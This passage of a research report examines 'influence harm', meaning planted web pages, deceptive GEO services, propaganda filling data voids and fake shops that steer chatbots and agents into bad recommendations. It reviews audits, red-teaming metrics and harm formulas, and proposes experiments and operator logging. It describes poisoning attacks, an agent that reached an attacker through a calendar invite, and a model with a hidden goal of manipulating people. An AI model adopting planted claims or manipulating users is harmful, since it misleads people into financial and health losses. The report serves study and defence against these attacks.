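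Microsoft linked more than 150 malicious addresses to the campaign, but it has less evidence that chatbots sent users to them. It had seen reports that users "may have been directed" to the sites by AI tools, and traffic records for some of the addresses listed chatbots as a possible source. It also published one chatbot answer containing such links, but said the example doesn't indicate a systemic problem with any AI service. Most of its account is about ordinary search results that the criminals had manipulated. Microsoft doesn't say how many victims there were or estimate how many came from a chatbot.

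The campaign nevertheless shows how much harm bad advice can do. Even a chatbot that can't install software can recommend a download that gives an attacker control of the computer once the user installs it.

### Paid promotion in China

In March 2026, a China Central Television exposé demonstrated deceptive generative engine optimization (GEO) with an invented fitness-tracking wristband that had technically impossible features. FORGE is based on this case. According to Caixin Global (2026), an industry insider used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about the wristband, and two AI models ranked it highly within days.

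Accounts of the demonstration differ. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that the broadcaster's own reporters created the product, and Luo and Chen's paper on FORGE gives the delay as hours rather than days. In every account, a small number of invented articles worked. This was a television demonstration with one product and two models, so it can't provide a success rate. The makers may have tried other products that failed, and a new product name is a data void.

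The broadcast is better evidence that there is a market for such services. China Media Project (2026) reports that sellers openly offer GEO on the shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) per three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes providers who promise to make a client's advertisement look like an authoritative "standard answer".

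These are sales claims, and nobody appears to have checked how often the providers deliver. Some of the 200 clients may have bought honest GEO. But a small supplement seller could afford these prices, and businesses elsewhere have tried similar methods, such as the memory prompts that Microsoft found behind web buttons.

### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether a single web page was enough to get AI assistants to repeat a false claim. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article on his little-visited personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his claim to be a champion.

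Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Germain needed about 20 minutes to plant a false claim about hot dogs. According to the article, this was easy because he had no competition on a topic that, in Google's data, practically nobody searches for. Southern described the same weakness in a report on a made-up concept that AI search tools cited within a week. Germain's claim was harmless, and almost nobody would have asked about it.

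### Propaganda and data voids

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited chatbots by asking them about false stories spread by Pravda, a network of websites that publishes large amounts of pro-Russian material. It presented the chatbots' failures as a sign that the network was influencing them. A study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* instead attributed the pattern to data voids, arguing that chatbots cite the network mainly when hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

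Much of the disagreement between audits comes from their choice of questions, and conflicting results can each be accurate for the questions asked. An auditor who starts from a list of false stories asks only about subjects on which propaganda exists, and often about details that reliable outlets never covered. Wider questions about the same war bring in thousands of ordinary news reports, so propaganda is a small part of what the model reads.

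The results of a newer test were more favourable than the early warnings. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story: a neutral one about whether the event had happened, and one that treated the story as true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

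In July 2026, six chatbots with web access each answered the 30 questions, giving 180 answers. They debunked the story about three quarters of the time. NPR's standard was fairly strict, since an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. One of Meta AI's answers fell short because it presented an invented magazine report as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

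NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which few other audits do. For this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so it could pass even if the user might have clicked on a bad link. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, although Google's summaries did much better than Bing's.

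Evidence about the sources behind the answers partly supports each side of the Pravda dispute. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that he has found more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits the data-void explanation. But Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or nothing better may have been available for the harder questions.

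The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately publish where nobody else has, but they suggest different remedies. A developer can block the network's sites if the network itself is the problem. But if the problem is a lack of reliable pages, another network could fill the same gap, so somebody has to publish the missing facts. Wack and other researchers found that models did much better on such questions once fact-checking articles had entered their training data.

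### How the choice of questions shapes the rate

Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and not typical of how people use its products. The same objection applies to nearly every audit. The rate that users actually face is an average weighted by how often they ask each kind of question:

overall rate = Σ (share of questions of kind *i* × rate for kind *i*)

An audit's overall rate of risky sites depends on its mix of questions. Suppose 2 percent of users' shopping questions concern regional shops, and that these produce risky sites 16 percent of the time, as in Podqi's test. Suppose the other 98 percent do so 3 percent of the time. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 16 + 0.98 × 3, or about 3.3 percent. If half of an auditor's questions concerned regional shops, the audit would report 9.5 percent for the same assistant. Only the companies that run the assistants know the real share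 of questions about regional shops.

Audits can also miss harm. Podqi and Netcraft could count only sites they recognized as bad, so they might have mistaken a new scam for a normal shop. Neither looked for invented reviews or test results on real businesses' websites. If the magnesium seller ships real pills from a real shop, both audits would count a recommendation to buy them as safe, even if the seller made up its claims about purity. NPR asked all its questions in English, and it cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

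An AI tool can give bad advice without having read any planted content. The British consumer organization Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions each on subjects such as money, law, health and travel, and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. To attribute an error to planted content, an auditor would have to see which pages the model read and ask again without the suspicious one.

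Publicity can also change the results. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. Anyone who repeated the audit with the same questions would find an improvement, but the fixes might not extend to the next false story. To measure progress, an auditor needs new questions of equal difficulty each time.

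### Documented losses

None of these audits followed users from an answer to a purchase. Podqi didn't track clicks or payments, and National Trading Standards and Microsoft counted websites rather than victims. The only evidence of loss is a few individual cases.

In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, AI editor Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and a pair of shorts from a website ChatGPT had recommended, which she took for a well-known brand's official site. The branding and photographs matched, and the 50 percent discount seemed good but not suspicious. When nothing arrived, she contacted the real company and learned that it had never received her order. OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and had acted against those it had identified.

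Caswell didn't check the site's address, even though she writes about AI for a living. Her case covers all four stages, from a fake page to a loss, but it is unclear whether the criminals designed the site for AI assistants or just for search engines. She sees the fraud as largely a problem of the web, and she might have found the same shop through Google.

In the other case with a known loss, the developer mentioned earlier lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* adds that Netcraft found at least five people who had copied malicious code into their own public projects. Some of the projects showed signs of being built with AI coding tools, but the article gives no figures for losses, and a coding tool that writes files is not read-only.

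The known cases involve two people and about $2,650, a tiny total for products with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody collects such cases systematically, so the total should not be treated as an estimate of the harm. A victim who reports a fake shop to a bank may not mention that a chatbot suggested it, and the bank has little reason to ask. The known cases are also the easiest kind to notice. Caswell discovered the fraud because her order never came, whereas someone who buys a real but useless supplement receives a parcel and may never complain.

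## How to measure influence harm

Nobody has yet traced planted content through to people's losses in a single study. Researchers have measured exposure, adoption and uptake separately, usually with different questions and products. They could estimate the resulting harm by combining two existing methods, a formula that multiplies the rates at each stage and an experiment that supplies the missing rates. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

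### Why attack success rate is not a harm measure

Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 did not define it.

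The measured rate of successful attacks depends heavily on the evaluator. Wan and colleagues had eight automated evaluators judge the same 520 responses from a small Llama 3 model. Their rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, while a human annotator's was 5.0 percent. The lowest-scoring evaluator mostly missed misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The highest-scoring one counted many refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about making bombs or weapons.

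Even with a perfect evaluator, the attack success rate wouldn't measure harm to users. Testers choose which attacks to try, so the rate doesn't show how often real users meet one. A planted page that works 2 percent of the time could do more damage than one that works 90 percent of the time, if millions of people ask the question the first page targets and nobody asks the other. The rate also doesn't reflect whether anyone follows the advice or how much they lose, so a $5 loss counts the same as a $5,000 one.

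*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) adds a seven-level severity scale, which grades an agent's actions by whether they were reversible, whether they affected other people and whether they gave someone new access. The scale revealed a failure that the success rate did not show. Removing an agent's email tool seemed to cut successful attacks from 40 percent to zero, but in one run the agent reached the attacker's address through a calendar invitation.

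However, the scale covers only actions. Of the 24 tools in the test, 14 were read-only, and Owiredu-Ashley set all of them to the lowest level, "no harmful effect". An agent that read a planted page and recommended a dangerous pill would get the same grade as one that gave good advice.

### The formula

The expected influence harm over a given period is:

expected harm = queries × exposure rate × adoption rate × uptake effect × average net loss

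"Queries" is the number of questions of one kind that people ask. The three rates cover the first three stages between a planted page and a loss. The average net loss is how much worse off people end up than if they had followed honest advice, averaged over the decisions that changed. If the man with insomnia pays $100 for magnesium pills when a $20 bottle would have worked as well, his net loss is $80.

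Advice can change many decisions and still cause no net loss. This probably happened in the book-choice experiment, where the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average.

Each rate applies only to cases that got through the previous stage, so all the rates must come from the same kind of query. Averages from a mixed set of questions can give the wrong answer, as these invented figures show:

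| Kind of question | Queries | Exposure rate | Adoption rate if exposed | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known products | 500,000 | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Obscure products | 500,000 | 1% | 35% | 1,750 |
| Both, using simple averages | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1,000 |

The simple averages undercount steered answers by 750, because planted pages reach the agent on the same questions where it is easiest to mislead. This pattern is realistic, since a lack of reliable pages tends to make the agent more likely both to see a planted page and to adopt its claims.

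Even queries on the same topic can differ in whether they find a particular source. In the falsified-dataset experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues, agents retrieved the dataset in 90.67 percent of runs with a minimal prompt but in 76.67 percent with a prompt asking for critical analysis, partly because some of their searches were too simple or too complex to find it.

The timing of exposure also affects how often agents adopt false conclusions. Zhu and colleagues found that deep-research agents did so in 40.5 percent of cases when the misleading material was present from the start, but in 85.5 percent when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An adoption rate measured in one setup would therefore be a poor estimate of the harm in the other.

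If the planted content promotes a real product, the agent might have recommended that product anyway. Only the additional recommendations caused by the planted content belong in the formula, so researchers also need to run the same queries without it.

### A worked example

Suppose people ask an advisory agent a million questions about supplements. Every input in this example is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Result so far |
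|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 queries |
| Exposure rate | 0.5% | 5,000 exposed queries |
| Adoption rate | 20% | 1,000 steered answers |
| Uptake effect | 10 percentage points | 100 changed purchases |
| Average net loss | $80 | $8,000 |

The expected harm is $8,000, or less than a cent per query. This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. The true figure would be $648,000 if the three rates and the loss were each three times too low, and about $99 if they were each three times too high. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should therefore give a range and say which inputs they measured.

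Now suppose the agent can buy products without asking. It reads the same pages and reaches the same 1,000 bad conclusions, but it buys the product every time and loses $80,000. This assumes that every order goes through and that an honest agent would never have bought the product. Leaving the decision to people prevents 900 of the 1,000 purchases.

The human decision therefore reduces the harm by a factor of 1 divided by the uptake effect, which is 10 in this example. Two results from the book-choice experiment give very different factors:

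| Comparison in the book-choice experiment | Difference | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to persuade, against a search page | 38.8 points | About 2.6 |
| Chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, against a search page | 4.4 points | About 23 |

Neither figure is an uptake effect, because neither compares steered advice with honest advice from the same agent. A misled agent's influence is probably between those of the two chatbots. The 4.4-point difference could also be due to chance. Judging by the standard errors Salvi and colleagues report, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 10 points, so the protection could be a factor of 10 or nearly complete.

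Both factors probably understate the protection for people who may buy nothing, as the much smaller effects in the browsing panel suggest.

The simple factor slightly overstates the protection if some people would have chosen the product without being steered. In the book-choice experiment, 22.4 percent of people using the search page chose a sponsored book. An agent that always bought one would have changed the choice only for the other 77.6 percent. Dividing 77.6 by 38.8 gives a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.6.

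These factors compare the harm per steered answer, but total harm also depends on how much people use each kind of agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. If people asked for advice 7.4 times as often as they let an agent buy, and everything else were equal, advisory agents would cause more total harm whenever the uptake effect exceeded about 14 points. Willingness in a survey is a poor guide to actual use, so operators would need to supply actual query counts.

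### Six groups in one experiment

Researchers could simultaneously vary whether the evidence contains planted content and what stands between that evidence and the purchase, to find the uptake effect and compare agents fairly.

Each participant needs a product for a stated purpose, such as a notebook for a walking trip, and writes a request in their own words. Five fictitious notebooks are available, and one of them, the target, is a poor fit. The clean pages describe all five accurately. The planted pages are identical except for false claims in favour of the target. The researchers assign participants at random to one of three intermediaries, with either clean or planted pages:

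- **A search page:** The participant reads the results and chooses a notebook.
- **An agent that advises:** The agent reads the same results and makes a recommendation, and the participant chooses.
- **An agent that acts:** The same agent, with the same instructions, reads the results and orders a notebook without asking.

The researchers then count how often the target is the final choice. These invented results show how to read the experiment:

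| Intermediary | Clean pages | Planted pages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Agent that advises | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Agent that acts | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

The experiment yields three contrasts:

- **The steering effect** is the increase that planted pages cause with a given intermediary. For the advisory agent, it is 15 points.
- **The harm the agent adds over ordinary search** is the advisory agent's steering effect minus the search page's: 15 − 5 = 10 points.
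- **The value of the human decision** is the acting agent's steering effect minus the advisory agent's: 50 − 15 = 35 points.

Multiplying any of these figures by the average loss per changed choice gives the harm in money. Dividing 15 by 50 gives a rough uptake effect of 30 points, if the planted pages influence participants only through the agent's recommendation. Because every participant in a planted group is exposed, researchers would have to measure the exposure rate separately, by sampling what agents retrieve from the live web.

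Without the search page for comparison, a critic could blame the agent for harm that the web would have caused anyway, or a developer could dismiss harm that the agent made worse.

The value of the human decision could be negative. In the experiment by Choi, Ali and colleagues, manipulation reduced people's accuracy more than it reduced the accuracy of AI agents deciding for them.

A person might also reject the target but choose another bad product. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) uses an economic model to compare shoppers without AI, those whose assistant gives them a shortlist of two products, and those whose agent selects one. In the model, shoppers with an assistant still compare the two products themselves, and either product can affect how they judge the other. Researchers should therefore record every product the advisory agent shows and measure the loss from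 whatever the participant chooses, even if it isn't the target.

### Earlier experiments with parts of this design

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. One group used a search engine and the other used an AI tool based on GPT-3.5. Both groups chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time on routine pairs. On the last pair, the AI tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. An estimated 93 percent of people with the search engine chose correctly on that pair, compared with 47 percent of those with the AI tool. No participant checked a figure again after getting a wrong answer.

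The model is obsolete and nobody planted its error, but the result shows why the comparison with search matters. Nearly everyone with a search engine got the last question right, so it wasn't unusually hard. Without that group, the researchers couldn't have known this.

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of a search page to test 261 people on health questions with known answers. The first version had only links, the second added a deliberately wrong AI summary, and the third added that summary and a chatbot that taught people how to check sources. The chatbot did not significantly improve people's answers. Neither this experiment nor the one with cars included an agent that acts or gave every group both clean and misleading evidence.

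Researchers already have settings for testing the missing group. One is the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built to test buying agents. Another is *SusBench* (2025), which used a browser extension to add manipulative designs to shopping pages, then gave people ordinary shopping tasks on them. It also tests agents, so people and agents can face the same manipulation.

### Sample size and safeguards

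To detect an increase from 20 to 25 percent with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 1,090 people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That means about 6,540 people in six groups. The acting agent could instead work from requests written by participants in the other groups, which would reduce the number to 4,360. Salvi and colleagues needed only 400 per group because they were looking for differences of about 10 points.

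Comparing two steering effects takes more people than measuring one, because each effect is a difference between two groups. Detecting a five-point gap between the effects of the advisory agent and the search page would take roughly 2,100 people per group. This is expensive but feasible, since the largest study of harmful manipulation recruited more than 10,000 people.

The pages should be frozen copies that only participants and their agents can reach. Luo and Chen took this approach because fake brands on the live web could mislead real users and might be impossible to remove. They also checked that their invented names didn't match real brands. When they asked models for recommendations without supplying any pages, an invented brand appeared in 5 of 1,680 trials, so the names rarely came up by chance. Xu and colleagues likewise used mock search results with made-up source links.

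The products offered should be fictitious and harmless, so that no participant ends up with a useless pill or a bad loan. But people may choose carelessly if nothing is at stake. Researchers could give each notebook a hidden cash value, based on how well it meets the participant's request, and tell participants that a better choice earns a larger bonus. The loss would then be the difference in bonus between the best notebook and the chosen one. Afterwards, the researchers should pay everyone the full bonus, so that no participant loses money because of a bad choice.

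Participants can't know in advance which claims are false, so they need a thorough explanation at the end. SusBench described its study to participants as a simulated online shopping experiment, then asked them what they had noticed and explained the manipulative designs. In a study of influence harm, the explanation should also cover the false claims in the planted pages, in case participants remember them as facts.

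Experiments with products like notebooks can't show how people choose medicines or pensions. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions to study more serious choices without exposing anyone to real risk. It would help to use both real bonuses, to measure losses on small purchases, and hypothetical choices, to see whether people become more careful when a mistake would matter more.

### Belief, behaviour and propensity

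The most extensive published evaluation of this kind is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, March 2026). In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health. Some health participants chose between two fictitious sleep supplements. One worked quickly but could leave them groggy in the morning, and the other was slower but safer.

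About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting an option. For half of them, its instructions forbade deception. For the other half, it was told to use manipulative tactics. The researchers measured three things:

- **Belief change:** Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted how many strengthened their original view and how many switched to the other side.
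- **Elicited behaviour:** Participants could take a step such as consulting an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.
- **Propensity:** An AI grader counted how many of the model's messages contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises.

In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. But these instructions often didn't increase the model's effect on beliefs and behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Reducing the number of manipulative messages might therefore not reduce the harm.

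The model had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on health. It didn't significantly change either kind of behaviour in the health studies. Participants who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than those who read the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its arguments duller and more repetitive.

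Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a rate measured in one country may be wrong for another.

These results can't be used directly in the harm formula. The information cards were slanted too, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to slanted text, whereas measuring an uptake effect requires a comparison with honest advice. Someone's willingness to pay for a trial also doesn't show that they would lose by it, because the supplement might suit them.

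The study reports odds ratios, which must be converted to percentage-point increases for use in the formula. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If a conversation doubles the odds and 10 percent of people would have bought the product anyway, the share who buy it rises to 18.2 percent, an increase of 8.2 points. If 50 percent would have bought it anyway, doubling the odds raises the share to 66.7 percent, an increase of 16.7 points. Because the conversion depends on the underlying shares, researchers should always publish them.

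### Entry and exit rates

An agent can steer people by moving a product up a list, even if it also recommends other products. To measure this, Davidson and colleagues compared each product's rank before and after someone altered its listing. They focused on the top *k* places, with *k* = 2 in lists of seven, because people rarely look further down.

The entry rate is the share of products outside the top two that move into it after the change. The exit rate is the share of products already in the top two that drop out. If *b* is the share of products in the top two before the change, the share afterwards is:

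new share = b × (1 − exit rate) + (1 − b) × entry rate

Suppose 40 percent of altered products started in the top two, with an exit rate of 10 percent and an entry rate of 30 percent. The share in the top two after the change is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54 percent. The net gain of 14 points doesn't show that the change helped 18 percent of the products and hurt 4 percent.

These rates are useful for measuring adoption because they exclude products the agent would have ranked highly anyway. They don't measure harm on their own, since nobody in the experiment read the lists. A move from third place to second may make little difference to a buyer, and the new second-place product may be good.

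### Detection and regret

How often users detect steering is a poor substitute for the uptake effect, though some researchers measure it because people who notice steering might be able to protect themselves. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent flagged none of the manipulative ones.

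A separate program monitored some of the conversations and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. People followed 53.7 percent of the steered recommendations with these warnings and 71.7 percent without them. The warnings did not lead people to flag significantly more messages or report greater awareness, so measuring only whether people detected manipulation would have missed the warnings' effect.

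Regret is a closer measure of loss. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell by 3.2 points among people for whom the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, among people who had used an ordinary search.

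Measuring regret lets people judge their own choices, which is useful when nobody else can say which book they should have picked. But some people may have given up a book they liked because they resented the manipulation. People also can't regret believing a false claim if they never learn it's false, so low regret doesn't prove that a recommendation did no harm.

### What an average hides

One planted page can steer many people at once. Suppose one scheme steers 1,000 answers every month, while another steers 100,000 in one month out of every 100 and none in the rest. Both average 1,000 a month, but the second could overwhelm a poison control centre or drain a small bank's deposits before anyone found the page.

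Asking a different assistant may not help people catch misleading advice. In FORGE, the same altered pages misled all 12 models at least some of the time. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), based on 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, reports that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. It also cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when Google displayed an AI summary and 15 percent when it didn't. People who click less have fewer chances to find a page that disagrees. An estimate of influence harm should therefore include both the average number of people one page could steer and the largest number it could plausibly steer.

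Losses also fall unevenly. The $8,000 loss in the worked example could be 100 people losing $80 each, or 99 losing $10 each and one, whose pills interacted with a heart medicine, losing $7,010. Averages by country, age or income could hide similar differences. An $80 loss also hurts a poor household more than a rich one. Researchers should report the median loss, the worst losses and who suffers them.

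Steered advice can also harm businesses. An honest supplement maker loses a sale whenever the advice sends a customer to a dishonest rival. Counting only buyers' losses would miss this harm, but adding the honest maker's full lost revenue would overstate it, because the maker also avoids the cost of making the product.

Some harms can't be convincingly measured in money. If steered advice switches 100 votes from one candidate to another, it could reverse an election decided by fewer than 200 votes but not one decided by 10,000. If the advice makes people distrust vaccines or courts, much of the damage may fall on people who never used the agent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also treats manipulation itself as a harm, even when the resulting decision turns out well, because it bypasses a person's reasoning.

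Researchers could report these harms in their own units, such as missed treatments, changed votes or people who believe a false claim. The formula's first four terms still give the number of changed decisions. A single dollar total would hide a choice about how much each vote or illness is worth.

### What operators should log and report

The companies that run assistants hold most of the missing data. They know how often people ask each kind of question and which pages the agent reads. A useful log would follow the same stages as the formula:

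| Stage | What to log | What to report for each kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The topic, and whether the agent could only advise or could also act | The number of queries |
| Exposure | The address, rank and saved text of each retrieved page, and any stored note the agent used | The share of sampled queries that retrieved planted content |
| Adoption | What the agent recommended, and any warning it gave | How often the recommendation changes when the planted content is removed |
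| Uptake | Clicks and purchases, if the user agrees to share them | The change in what people choose after steered advice |
| Loss | Refunds, complaints and reported injuries | Total, median and worst known losses, and the most people affected by one page |

An operator can run the adoption test without new users by replaying a sample of old queries with the saved pages, then removing the suspicious page and checking whether the recommendation changes. Model outputs vary between runs, so each query needs several runs with the page and several without it. The test requires the saved text because a seller can edit or delete a page after it has influenced a recommendation.

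Uptake is harder to measure, because an operator can't ethically send bad advice to randomly chosen customers. But when the operator discovers and blocks a planted page, it can compare the change in sales of the promoted product with the change for similar products over the same period. This comparison is weaker than a randomized experiment, because publicity about the scam could also reduce sales.

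These logs would contain sensitive questions about health, money and relationships. Operators could sample queries instead of keeping them all, remove names, delete the text after a fixed period and publish only totals. Another option is the program in *AI Watchdog*, which uses an open-weight model that could eventually run on the user's own device without sending the conversation to another company. The program is also independent of the chatbot it monitors, so it doesn't depend on operators reporting their own failures.

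Whoever does the grading should define harm, publish the grader's instructions and cut-off score, and check the grader's judgements against a sample labelled by people, as Wan and colleagues advise for red-teaming studies. Otherwise, an operator could halve its reported adoption rate just by changing the grader.

Operators could also spot-check answers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for marketplace listings, concentrating on topics where planted pages are most likely or mistakes would be most serious. When they find a planted page that reached many people, they could also use the log to identify and warn those who received the advice, some of whom may not have acted on it yet.
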